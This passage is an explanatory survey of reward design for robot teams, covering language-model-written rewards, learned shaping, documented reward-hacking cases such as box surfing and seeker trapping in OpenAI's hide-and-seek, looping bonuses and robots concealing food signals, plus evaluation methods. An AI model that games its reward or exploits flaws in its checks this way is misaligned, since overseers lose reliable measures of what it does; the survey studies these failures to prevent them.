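Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, replaced the people with a language model and used the comparisons for credit assignment. If one robot approaches the right switch while its teammate wanders off, it is hard to tell whether the team is better off. The program therefore prompts the model to judge each robot separately and to assume that the teammate will act well. Each robot's reward is the change in its own score, σᵢ(s′) − σᵢ(s).

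Asking the model the same question several times reduces the effect of inconsistent answers. If a fraction p of the answers prefer s′, the score difference that best fits that pair alone is ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 2.2 when 90% of the answers agree, 0.4 when 60% do, and 0 when they split evenly. Repetition doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

The experiments covered three small simulated tasks, with three random seeds for each method. In one task, two agents had to press two switches to open a door. Teams trained with GPT-4o's judgments reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps. They learned faster than teams trained by value decomposition or by MAPPO, a common method that trains agents with a centralised critic. The value-decomposition teams improved much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, beyond the end of the comparison, so the result mainly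 shows an advantage in learning speed.

People still supplied much of the strategy in this study. For a rescue task, they wrote in the prompt that one agent should help the victims it could reach while the other cleared the blocked paths. The judgments labelled "human" came from a hand-written rule, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with people's own comparisons.

### Rewards written as code

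A language model can also write the reward function itself. Eureka, a 2023 system for single robots, gives the model a task description and parts of the simulator's code. The model writes several reward functions, and Eureka trains a policy with each. It keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task, shows the model how the value of each term in that reward changed during training, and asks for improved versions. According to *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

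In one round described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Later rounds tend to bring smaller gains, probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums and the model mainly changes the weights.

Choi, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *CRAFT*, extended this approach to pairs of robots:

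1. A language model divides the job into subtasks, such as approaching a pot, gripping it and lifting it.
2. It writes a reward for the current subtask, and the program trains the robots with MAPPO.
3. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, checks pictures and measurements of the robots' behaviour.
4. If the robots failed, that model examines how each reward term changed and suggests a revision. The program retrains the robots up to three times.
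5. The robots carry their best policy into the next subtask.

In one run, two robot arms kept a pot level but didn't lift it to the required 5 cm. The model raised the weight on lifting from 80 to 200, halved the weight on balance and stopped squaring the height, and the arms then lifted the pot. If the lifting term was simply the weight times the squared height in metres, the revision raised its value at the target from 80 × 0.05² = 0.2 to 200 × 0.05 = 10.

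The table gives each method's average success rate in simulation over the best three of five attempts. Two four-legged robots had to pass through a narrow gate in one task and get one of them to the top of a seesaw in another. In a third task, two robot arms had to lift a pot.

| Method | Gate | Seesaw | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulator's own reward** | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| **Eureka** | 83% | 15% | 41% |
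| **CRAFT's final rewards, without subtasks** | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| **CRAFT** | 78% | 59% | 95% |

CRAFT needed its curriculum of subtasks, because its rewards worked much less well without them. Choi and colleagues limited Eureka to nine training runs, fewer than in its original design, to match CRAFT's budget. The averages leave out each method's two worst attempts, and some of CRAFT's attempts never succeeded. Without further training, a CRAFT policy got two real four-legged robots through the gate in 13 of 20 trials.

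Zhu and colleagues had a language model write both a reward and a simple starting policy for their shape-forming robots before training, and it did not revise either afterwards. The reward was 1 when a robot was inside the shape, was clear of its neighbours and had finished exploring nearby empty space, and 0 otherwise. During training, the program penalised actions that differed from the starting policy's.

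These robots covered 58.4% of the target area on average, about the same as the expert controller and more than the robots with the hand-written reward. But the robots with the hand-written reward trained without a starting policy, so this doesn't show that the language model's reward was better. Without the starting policy, robots trained with the model's reward learned more slowly and still collided in some shapes after 4,000 episodes. Zhu and colleagues also report success on eight real robots. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes their system as one of the few combining language models and multi-agent learning that researchers have tested on hardware.

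The language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, needed a lot of help. It wrote a suitable policy and reward in 68.5% of 200 trials when given guiding questions and ready-made functions for tasks like finding neighbours. Without the functions, the rate fell to 2.5%. Newer models may need less help.

More recent work has tried to make rewards easier to reuse or check. *GARDEN* (2026) describes a program that develops one reward for a family of related scenarios and applies it unchanged to new ones. It outperformed an alternative modelled on Eureka (79.2%) and one with fixed diagnostic feedback (84.2%). Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, restricted the reward programs that a model could write and trained each team from scratch with MAPPO. They report more deliveries, with the largest gains where agents had to pass through bottlenecks.

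Writing the reward automatically doesn't by itself solve credit assignment. CRAFT uses one reward for the whole team, while Zhu and colleagues' robots each receive a reward based on their own surroundings. *LERO* (2025) identifies credit assignment as a major gap in this research. *QLLM* (2025) addresses it by having a language model write the function that relates each agent's estimated return to the team's. Other value-decomposition methods fix this function in advance or learn it.

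### Robots that learn their own shaping rewards

Each robot can also have a small network that produces its shaping rewards. After every action, the network calculates an extra reward Rᵢ from what the robot observed and did. The robot updates its policy using

r + αRᵢ(s, a, s′)

where r is the reward the designer supplied and α is the weight on the learned part. The program updates the reward network along with the policy, and the cycle repeats.

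*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, November 2025) tested this on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each method had three runs of 5,000 episodes.

| Training method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Centralised critic (MAPPO)** | 1.92 | 0.273 |
| **Independent learning** | −23.19 | 0.960 |
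| **Independent learning with learned shaping** | −24.20 | 0.888 |

Akella offers three explanations for the poor result with learned shaping. All the agents were changing at once, so what each one learned soon went out of date. Each agent also struggled to work out its own contribution, because the number of combinations of teammates' actions grows exponentially with the number of teammates. With five actions each, two teammates have 25 combinations and nine have about two million. Finally, a reward network whose input covers only one agent's surroundings can reward actions that help that agent but not the team.

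The experiment doesn't test these explanations separately. Independent learners did almost as badly without learned shaping as with it, and the difference of 1.01 was not statistically significant. Most of the gap therefore comes from something other than the learned rewards. The MAPPO agents also had a higher learning rate and more updates from each batch of experience, so the centralised critic was not the only difference.

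The last column raises another problem, because MAPPO had by far the highest reward but covered the fewest landmarks. Akella interprets this as better strategic positioning. But the simulator's own reward only penalises distance and collisions, so a positive average must include the bonuses that Akella added.

Liu and colleagues' footballers learned teamwork without a centralised critic. They trained for billions of steps, compared with at most 125,000 for Akella's agents, and an outer loop selected players by match results. Robots that learn their own rewards also need an outside measure of this kind, because a reward network that learned only to increase its robot's total reward could give a higher reward for everything.

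### Exploiting the selection score

Rewards found by automated search can still be misspecified, because people choose the selection score. If the score differs from what they want, the outer loop can find rewards that exploit the difference, just as robots exploit a faulty reward in the inner loop.

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies trained on simulated humanoid tasks scored above 75%, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well, which showed that the score itself was faulty. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the policies, and both were co-authors of the paper, but the hand-written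 policies' scores and the measured force don't depend on their opinions.

The same problem appeared in Choi and colleagues' comparison. Eureka selected rewards only by whether the arms lifted the pot at least 10 cm without tilting it too far. Its best policy did this with the arms in unnatural positions that would be hard to reproduce on real robots.

Winning matches seems harder to exploit, but a team's rating still depends on its opponents. In a tournament among ten of Liu and colleagues' teams, A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. The ratings put B first and A fifth. A program that kept only the highest-rated teams could discard A, even though A won or drew most of its matches against B.

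If a vision-language model provides the selection score, its mistakes can also determine which policy is kept. Choi and colleagues checked their model on 35 final policies, and it accepted 7 of the 12 that had succeeded and none of the 23 that had failed. Rejecting a good policy mainly wastes training time, while accepting a bad one can end the search. With only 23 failures in the sample, the true rate of accepting failed policies could be as high as about 12%. Even if the rate were 5% and errors were independent, a program that tried nine failing policies would have a 37% chance of accepting at least one.

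Video may not show enough to judge whether a robot has completed its task. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of task completion from video correlated strongly with the benchmark score for simple arm tasks (0.78) but only weakly for humanoids (0.26). Some of what matters, such as contact forces, is hard to see. A vision-language model given only the video would have the same difficulty, so the designer should also give it the relevant measurements.

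When a program picks the best of many rewards, its selection favours lucky results, even if the score it uses is valid. Suppose 16 rewards all produce teams that succeed 50% of the time, and the program tests each team 20 times. The highest score will average about 70%. Testing the chosen team again will show its true success rate, but finding a fault in the score itself requires a measure that the program did not use for selection.

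## Known cases of unintended team behaviour

Robots sometimes earn a high return in a way nobody wanted, whether a person or a program wrote their reward. The cause may be a bonus that they can collect repeatedly, a mistake in the simulator or the rules of the arena, or a reward that makes teammates compete with one another. Two of the oldest examples involve single learners, but the same problems can occur in teams.

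### Bonuses that robots can collect repeatedly

Possession matters in football, so Andre and Teller tried to improve a football player by giving it an extra reward for touching the ball. The player instead learned to stay beside the ball and touch it rapidly, over and over. This account is second-hand, from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Andre and Teller's own paper, *Evolving Team Darwin United*, describes a simulated team that they developed by genetic programming, which repeatedly keeps and varies the programs that score best. If the ball-touching player was part of that project, its behaviour came from selection rather than reinforcement learning.

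A very small bonus for touching the ball can lead a player to keep touching it instead of scoring. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and ends the match, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the player can touch the ball on every second step. A bonus of b per touch then adds up to b / (1 − 0.99²), or about 50b. At b = 0.02, touching the ball forever is worth slightly more than scoring immediately.

Ng and colleagues trace such bugs to bonuses that are not potential-based, and they show how to build suitable potentials from distances and subgoals.

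Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) report a similar fault in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They wanted a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, far from the goal, each lap takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for distance lost, ten laps bring as much reward as riding 600 metres straight to the goal, and the bicycle can keep circling for more. Randløv and Alstrøm also noted that circles of a certain size are very stable to ride, so the learner could collect the reward with little risk of falling. If the reward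 function subtracts as much for each metre lost as it adds for each metre gained, a full lap brings no net reward. The progress reward for Pasumarti and colleagues' racing drones works this way.

A similar fault appeared in 2004 on a real robot, a small Lego one that researchers rewarded for staying on a marked path. It could go forward, left or right, and they expected it to follow the path round its bends. Instead, it alternated left and right turns to zigzag slowly backwards, and so travelled the first straight section again and again. The researchers then added a reward for moving forward.

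### How large a drop penalty has to be

In foraging, if a robot receives a bonus of 1 for picking up an item and no penalty for dropping it, the robot picks up and drops the same item repeatedly, earning 1 each time. A penalty larger than 1 for dropping the item removes this gain if the drop comes soon after the pick-up. If the robot holds the item for longer, discounting can reduce the penalty until it no longer outweighs the bonus.

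Suppose a robot also receives 1 for delivering an item to a station 20 steps away, and γ is again 0.99. As in the earlier warehouse example, the pick-up-and-drop loop earns more than delivering items, with a total discounted reward of about 50 compared with 5.5. To make delivering earn more without a drop penalty, the designer would have to reward a delivery more than 19 times as much as a pick-up.

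With a drop penalty p, a robot that holds the item for k steps before dropping it earns 1 − γᵏp per cycle.

| Drop penalty | Cycle value if the robot holds the item for 1 step | Cycle value if it holds the item for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | −0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1.7 | −0.68 | −0.03 |

At p = 1.1, the fast loop loses reward, but a slow loop still gains reward because the penalty comes late. The slow loop yields only about 0.8 in total, so a robot that can deliver has no reason to use it, though a robot that cannot reach the station might. The carrying potential described earlier avoids this problem by subtracting a little reward on every step that a robot holds an item.

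A very large drop penalty can make an untrained team stop acting, just as a collision penalty can. If a robot earns 1 for each item it lifts but drops 40% of them and loses 3 each time, it averages 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 per lift. The penalty also must not apply when the robot sets an item down at the station, and Matarić's event rewards made this exception.

Another way to prevent this loop is to give the bonus only once per item. In a team, the program then has to record which items have already earned a bonus. If it records only which robots have received a bonus for each item, a hundred robots can take turns lifting the same box and collect a hundred bonuses. An observer might mistake this for cooperation. A football bonus for completed passes has a similar weakness, because two players can stand a metre apart and pass to each other for the whole match.

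### Hide-and-seek and the physics of boxes

In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. The arena contained walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward.

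After that, every hider received 1 on each step when all the hiders were out of sight, and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square received −10. The reward included no term for using boxes or ramps, but both teams learned to use them.

| Stage | New behaviour | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| **Running and chasing** | hiders flee and seekers follow | early in training |
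| **Fort building** | hiders lock boxes together or against walls | after about 25 million games |
| **Ramp use** | seekers climb over the walls on ramps | about 75 million games later |
| **Ramp defence** | hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | about 10 million games later |
| **Box surfing** | seekers ride on a box to the fort | after about 380 million games in total |
| **Surf defence** | hiders lock every box before they build | last |

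The researchers welcomed most of this behaviour, because they wanted to see whether competition would produce tool use without a reward for it, and forts and ramps are legitimate tools. They expected ramp defence to be the final stage, so box surfing surprised them.

To surf, a seeker used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then grabbed the box and moved off. This worked because the simulator let an agent move itself without touching the ground, and any box it held moved with it. Once the seeker could see over the wall, its reward rose from −1 to 1 per step. A real robot standing on a crate could not move the crate by driving its wheels.

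The researchers left surfing in the game, and the hiders learned to counter it by locking all the boxes. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during the preparation period than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders cooperated well, but against a threat that exists only in the simulator. A robot team trained this way would take the same precaution in the real world, where it is useless, and an engineer who looked only at the hiders would have trouble explaining why.

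In a less productive exploit, Baker and colleagues report, hiders ran away from the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. According to a second-hand summary of OpenAI's findings on the technology site Packt Hub, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran endlessly if there was no penalty for leaving. This worked because a hider that nobody could see earned the same reward outside the arena as in a fort. The penalty of 10 for leaving changed that. Being seen instead of hidden lowers the reward by 2 per step, so the penalty cancels out the gain from five steps of successful hiding.

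Packt Hub also describes two faults in how the simulator handled collisions. Hiders used one to force the ramps out of the play area, which left the seekers no way to climb. Seekers used the other to launch themselves upwards by running at a ramp against a wall at the right angle. In a simpler arena, Baker and colleagues gave agents a negative reward for taking objects outside, which would discourage the hiders' trick. The seekers' trick requires fixing the simulator, because a penalty for jumping too high would address only one effect of the faulty collisions.

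Varying the arena did not prevent box surfing. The researchers changed the walls, boxes, starting positions and team sizes from game to game, a common way to stop agents from relying on the quirks of one layout, but every version used the same physics. Agents reached all six stages when the walls and starting positions varied, and only two when everything stayed fixed. More variety gave them more chances to discover what the simulator allowed. An engineer who suspects that a behaviour exploits the physics therefore has to vary the physics too, or replay the behaviour in a second simulator.

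### Trapping the seekers instead of guarding the food

In another version of the game, the agents exploited the rules rather than the physics. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets over a central square and removed the reward for hiding. Whenever a seeker collected a pellet, every seeker received a reward of 3 and the hiders lost the same amount. The three hiders had 100 steps to prepare while the two seekers could not move. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

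The hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box without blocking its teammates' way out. The researchers called this completely surprising.

Trapping the seekers in a corner was probably easier than enclosing the food. The sides of the food square were two thirds as long as those of the arena, so the seven available boxes could have enclosed it completely only if each box was about 38% as long as the arena. Closing off a corner took only two boxes. The reward counted only the food that the seekers collected, so trapping them was rewarded as highly as guarding every pellet.

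The hiders already had a penalty of 1 for going too close to the wall after the preparation phase. The researchers tried changing it.

| Penalty for going near the wall | Training steps before the trap appeared | Variation in the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | all the hiders got out |
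| Throughout the game | 140 billion | hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

The strictest penalty delayed the trap and made the hiders use a tool to build it, but did not prevent it. As long as the seekers stood still and anyone could push them, the trap remained the easiest solution. Fixing the seekers to the floor during preparation would probably have worked better than any of these penalties.

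The agents could also ignore part of a reward if earning it was too hard. In a version with both a hiding reward and a food reward, food appeared at changing positions within a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders built a fort around the whole square after about 45 billion training steps. When its sides were a quarter as long, the hiders built a small fort for themselves and ignored the food. The small fort was enough to earn the hiding reward, and a larger one would have taken more work and left more gaps to defend. All these results are first-hand and come from simulated games.

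### Robots that stopped advertising food

Teammates can also work against one another without exploiting any fault in the physics. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), groups of ten robots searched a 3-metre-square arena containing food and poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the coloured paper beneath them. Each robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Robots could also emit blue light, which the others could see.

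The robots evolved in a physics-based simulation of real hardware rather than learning by reinforcement. The researchers scored 1,000 robots individually, kept the best 200, and combined and mutated their control settings to make the next generation. They repeated this for 500 generations in each of 20 separate populations.

At first, the robots emitted blue light at random. As they became better at finding food and staying there, more of the blue light came from near the food, and other robots learned to follow it. The researchers measured how well the light indicated the food's direction by dividing each robot's view into four quarters and ranking them from brightest to dimmest. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of time when the food lay in each of these ranked quarters, the information is

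I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The measure *I* is 0 when a robot can infer nothing about the food's direction from the light, and 1 when it can always infer the direction. In the main experiment, *I* peaked at about 0.12 in the sixteenth generation. A value of 0.12 would result if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

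The information then fell sharply over the next 30 generations. The robots emitted less light overall and much less near the food, and from about the fiftieth generation they were more likely to light up near the poison. In a comparison experiment, the robots had to emit light at random and could not evolve to suppress it. The information stayed higher in that experiment, and the attraction to blue light kept growing.

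Emitting light carried no direct penalty, but only eight robots could feed at once, and they pushed one another off the food when it was crowded. Suppose two robots are feeding, and one emits light that helps six others arrive 100 time units sooner. The six gain 600 points in total, and the signaller gains none. If the crowd later pushes the signaller out for 60 time units, it loses 60 points. A robot whose signals slightly lower its score is less likely to be among the 200 that the researchers keep.

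The signals never disappeared. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, so there was less to gain by hiding it. Rare mutations also kept reintroducing some light.

Mitri and colleagues were studying how animals come to conceal information, and they expected the robots to suppress it. An engineer who wanted robots to share what they found would consider this a failure, but might choose the same scoring rule, which rewards each robot for the time it spends at the food.

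A learning robot with this individual reward would have the same incentive to keep its light off. However, it might not learn to do so, because the effect of one flash on its own return might be too small to detect. The experiment does not test this.

The remedy is to reward each robot for its teammates' success as well as its own. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* argues that the more closely each robot's interest matches the group's welfare, the better the swarm does on the user's objective. In the example where signalling loses a robot 60 points and gains its teammates 600, adding just over a tenth of its teammates' scores to its own would make signalling worthwhile. A fully shared score would also work, though one robot's effect on it is usually hard to detect. Either change would also give the robots a reason to stop signalling once the eight places were full.

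The identical forwards in Balch's football teams and the lazy agents described by Sunehag and colleagues are related failures. In both, one robot's reward or early progress discourages another from doing useful work.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent first-hand cases tend to appear in papers on other subjects, where a failure that doesn't support the argument is easy to leave out. Four of the cases described earlier were reported for different reasons, none of which was to record a failure. Pasumarti and colleagues counted blocking, seen in a race between real drones, among the skills that emerged from competition. Choi and colleagues mentioned the awkward positions of their simulated robot arms to show the weakness of a rival method. Díez and Aznar described simulated robots that froze or spun to justify their final weights. Ševčík reported the idle archers as part of a comparison of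 rewards in a video game.

### Why published cases don't show how common failures are

Researchers normally fix a faulty reward before running the experiments they publish. If a laboratory tries ten rewards and nine produce robots that spin, freeze or circle, its paper may describe only the tenth. That reward then appears to have worked the first time, and readers may expect the same of their own.

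Reward functions sometimes include penalties that were added to fix earlier failures. In hide-and-seek, the penalty for leaving the arena looks like an ordinary boundary rule, but it was added after hiders ran away with boxes. Su and Aouf's drone reward has separate penalties for circling, hovering and repeating a route. Their early drones may have done all of these things, or the designers may have foreseen them, but the formula doesn't show which.

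In its account of hide-and-seek, OpenAI states that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. This supports the suspicion that such failures are common, but it is an experienced team's impression rather than a count. To measure the actual rate, researchers would have to record every reward they tried, including those they quickly abandoned.

Failures that are easy to see are also more likely to be published. A player that repeatedly taps the ball is obvious and makes a good story. The failure was harder to see in Mitri and colleagues' robots, which learned to conceal food over the same generations in which they became much better at finding it. Someone tracking only the time spent at the food would have seen steady improvement. The researchers discovered the concealment because they had decided in advance to measure where the robots emitted light.

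Accounts of these cases can also change as people retell them. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a bicycle that goes in circles because balancing earns a bonus and turning towards the goal is risky. Randløv and Alstrøm originally attributed the circling to a reward for riding towards the goal with no penalty for riding away. Both explanations are plausible for some bicycle, but they lead to different repairs. Lowering the balancing bonus would not have helped Randløv and Alstrøm, because their bicycle was collecting a reward for progress.

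Most of the detailed cases come from simulators, where agents can play hundreds of millions of games and nobody has to stop them. A physical robot gets far fewer chances to discover a loophole in its reward, and a person nearby may switch it off before it learns to exploit one. There may be fewer cases with physical robots because they train less and people supervise them more closely, so the difference is weak evidence that they are less affected by bad rewards.

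### From symptom to remedy

The same symptom can have several causes, so the table lists the one to check first. It includes frozen teams and learned miscoordination, which need different fixes than reward hacking does.

| Visible symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A robot repeats a small action, such as lifting or touching, and finishes few jobs | It can collect a bonus repeatedly | Give the bonus once per item, or replace it with a potential |
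| A robot circles or goes back and forth | The reward pays for progress but charges nothing for retreat | Charge as much for retreat as for progress |
| Agents move in ways that real robots could not | The simulator's physics are faulty | Repair the physics and retrain |
| Agents leave the work area or take equipment out of it | They lose nothing by leaving | Add a wall or a boundary penalty |
| The team scores well by disabling another robot | The rules make this the cheapest solution | Change the rule that allows it before adjusting penalties |
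| Robots ignore one part of the job | That part costs more effort than it earns | Make it easier at first, or raise its weight |
| Robots conceal what they find or take one another's work | Each receives only its own reward | Add part of the teammates' rewards, or use a difference reward |
| All the robots crowd into the same job | They cannot sense one another, or individual rewards favour one role | Add a sensor for teammates, then try a shared or difference reward |
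| One robot stays idle while the others work | It has become lazy, or it is usefully keeping out of the way | Make it work, train further and compare deliveries |
| The whole team stands still | The collision penalty is too high, or the robots are deadlocked | Clear the way for one robot; if it still won't move, lower the penalty |
| Robots work together but keep choosing a poor joint plan | They have settled on a worse equilibrium | Train new teams with different potentials and compare them on the team metric |

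## Testing whether the team does what was intended

A table of symptoms helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. To accept or reject a trained team, an engineer also needs tests for problems nobody has noticed yet. These tests can follow seven steps, starting in the simulator and ending with real robots.

### 1. Score the team on a metric it never learned from

The engineer should choose the team metric and its passing value before training starts. The training program must not use this metric as a reward or to choose among rewards. The engineer then trains a team under each candidate reward and scores all the teams in the same way.

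The table shows an invented training run under the warehouse reward of 0.1 for a pick-up and 1 for a delivery.

| Training steps | Pick-ups per hour | Deliveries per hour | Reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 | 30 | 34 |
| 2 million | 100 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 million | 400 | 50 | 90 |
| 4 million | 900 | 20 | 110 |

The reward rises throughout, but deliveries fall after two million steps as the robots learn to lift items and put them back. Someone who watched only the reward would keep the last version, which delivers the least. A team trained without the pick-up bonus might make 58 deliveries an hour for a reward of 58. That team would be much better than the last version, even though its reward would be about half as high.

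The engineer also has to choose the test conditions in advance. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reanalysed published results from simulated StarCraft battles. Over all 14 maps, a method called QMIX beat the simpler value decomposition of Sunehag and colleagues. On six of the maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the difference disappeared.

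A metric stops being independent once the engineer has used it to choose among many rewards, so it is worth keeping some floor plans and order lists for a single final test. Even then, a team that damages goods can pass if the test counts only deliveries.

### 2. Train again with different random seeds

The same reward can lead to several stable joint policies, and a single training run shows only one of them. Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten runs and 95% confidence intervals. They reviewed 75 papers on cooperative learning and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

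An average score can hide differences in strategy. Suppose robot 1 learns to go first at the narrow doorway in six of ten runs, and robot 2 does in the other four. All ten teams earn the same total, so the engineer should report the six-to-four split as well as the score. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) does this for two small coordination games. The researchers trained 320 joint policies for each game, tested every pair together, and reported what percentage fell into each group of compatible policies.

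A strategy that appears in one run out of ten on average has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being missed in ten runs. It takes 29 runs to reduce that chance below 5%.

The engineer repeats the training to test the reward, but the warehouse will use the team from only one run. After choosing the best run, the engineer should test that team again on new episodes. Gorsane and colleagues suggest 320 episodes for this test, ten times as many as for each check during training.

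### 3. Remove reward terms one at a time

To find out what a reward term does, the engineer can run an ablation, which means removing the term, retraining the team with several seeds and comparing the results on the team metric rather than on total reward.

Removing a single reward term can be misleading when another term does the same job. In a hypothetical example, drones are rewarded for entering new cells and penalised for flying in loops.

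| Reward terms | Drones that reach their goals |
|---|---|
| Both | 80% |
| No loop penalty | 79% |
| No reward for new cells | 78% |
| Neither | 45% |

Removing either term alone makes almost no difference, but the drones need at least one of them. With ten seeds per test, removing each term of a ten-term reward in turn takes 100 training runs, and removing every pair takes another 450. Most engineers have the time or computing power to test only the pairs whose terms seem likely to overlap.

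Gorsane and colleagues found that about 40% of the 2021 papers they reviewed had no ablations. They were concerned with parts of the learning algorithm, but rewards need the same test.

A shaping term may affect only how fast a team learns, so the engineer should compare teams trained with and without it partway through training as well as at the end.

### 4. Remove or replace a robot

Suppose five robots deliver 100 items an hour. The engineer repeats the test five times, removing a different robot each time. If the other four still deliver 100 items without robot 3, robot 3 is either leaving the work to the others or, like the resting robots in Aina and Ha's tunnel, helping by staying out of the way. If deliveries fall to 40 without robot 5, the team depends on it too heavily. Two robots that cover for each other will both seem unnecessary, so the engineer should also test removing pairs.

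Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, use the difference reward as a quicker test. At each step, the program copies the simulator and replays the step with robot i doing nothing. The robot's importance is the average loss of team reward:

Importance of robot i = (1/T) Σ (rₜ − rₜ without robot i's action)

In a foraging game where three agents had fixed strengths of 1, 2 and 3, this measure ranked them correctly. It also showed that in some teams with separate networks, a few agents did most of the work. The Shapley value, a more thorough measure, averages an agent's contribution over every possible smaller team. With 20 agents, calculating it for a single step took about two hours.

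This measure, like other difference rewards calculated one step at a time, misses delayed effects, such as clearing an aisle for a later delivery. Removing the robot for a whole test avoids this problem.

Mahjoub and colleagues also point out that an inactive robot can still block the others. A robot that breaks down in an aisle becomes an obstacle, while one that leaves to charge does not, so an engineer has reason to test the team both with the robot stopped in place and with it removed. Replacing the robot's actions with random ones is a poorer test of its contribution. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) found that doing nothing gave more faithful values, because the substitute actions brought penalties of their own.

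Replacing a robot with one from another training run shows whether the team relies on a convention specific to its own run. Suppose robot 1 goes first at the doorway in team A, and robot 2 goes first in team B. The table gives the total reward for each pairing.

| | Robot 2 from team A (waits) | Robot 2 from team B (goes) |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 from team A (goes)** | 3 | −8 |
| **Robot 1 from team B (waits)** | 0 | 3 |

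Both original teams work perfectly, but the mixed teams either collide or wait forever. Researchers call testing mixed teams cross-play. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses a table of cross-play results, with one entry for every pair of policies, to identify which conventions a group of agents has learned.

How well agents work with partners they didn't train with varies between tasks. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), agents trained by one method for a card game played well with their own partners but with no others. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) reports generally lower returns for mixed teams in a predator-prey game and in StarCraft battles. But in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five training runs did about as well with one another as with copies of themselves, perhaps because the roads had lanes and the drivers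 had fewer conventions to invent.

Different seeds seem to be a fair substitute for different implementations of the same method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) discarded 11 of 22 implementations because their policies performed poorly even with their own partners, and found no meaningful difference between pairing seeds and pairing implementations in the other 11. The researchers also warn that a few weak seeds can distort the average. If three of eight seeds are weak, they appear in 18 of the 28 possible pairings, so the engineer should look at every pairing.

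A team with a poor cross-play score can still be acceptable if every robot will always run the policy it trained with, because a private convention then does no harm. The convention becomes dangerous when the warehouse updates half the fleet or buys robots from another supplier. The engineer should also test larger and smaller teams if the number of robots will change, since a convention that works for four robots may jam an aisle when there are eight.

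### 5. Measure behaviour directly

The team metric can stay high while the robots' behaviour gets worse. The engineer should record each robot's idle time, its share of the deliveries and its near-collisions. An average idle time of 20% could mean that every robot is occasionally idle or that one robot in five never works.

Near-collisions give a warning before the first crash. A simple measure is the time to collision, which is the gap between two robots divided by the speed at which the gap is shrinking. Robots 2 metres apart and closing at 1 metre per second have two seconds left. The engineer can count how often the time to collision falls below a chosen limit.

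Measuring whether robots have specialised is harder. Social entropy requires somebody to sort them into groups, and it ignores how different the groups are. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, instead compare the actions that two robots' policies would choose from the same observation. For one action, such as steering, suppose each policy gives a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The distance between them is

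√((μᵢ − μⱼ)² + (σᵢ − σⱼ)²)

Averaging this over many observations from test runs gives the behavioural distance d(i, j) between the two robots. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the average distance over all pairs:

SND = 2 Σ d(i, j) / (n(n − 1)), summed over pairs with i < j

In one test, four agents steered a rowing boat, two on each side. The best policy was for the two sides to push with opposite forces, 1 and −1, which are a distance of 2 apart. Four of the six pairs of agents were on opposite sides, so the ideal SND, the average distance over all pairs, was 4 × 2 / 6 = 1.33. Teams held to this value got more reward than teams held to 0.5 or 2.

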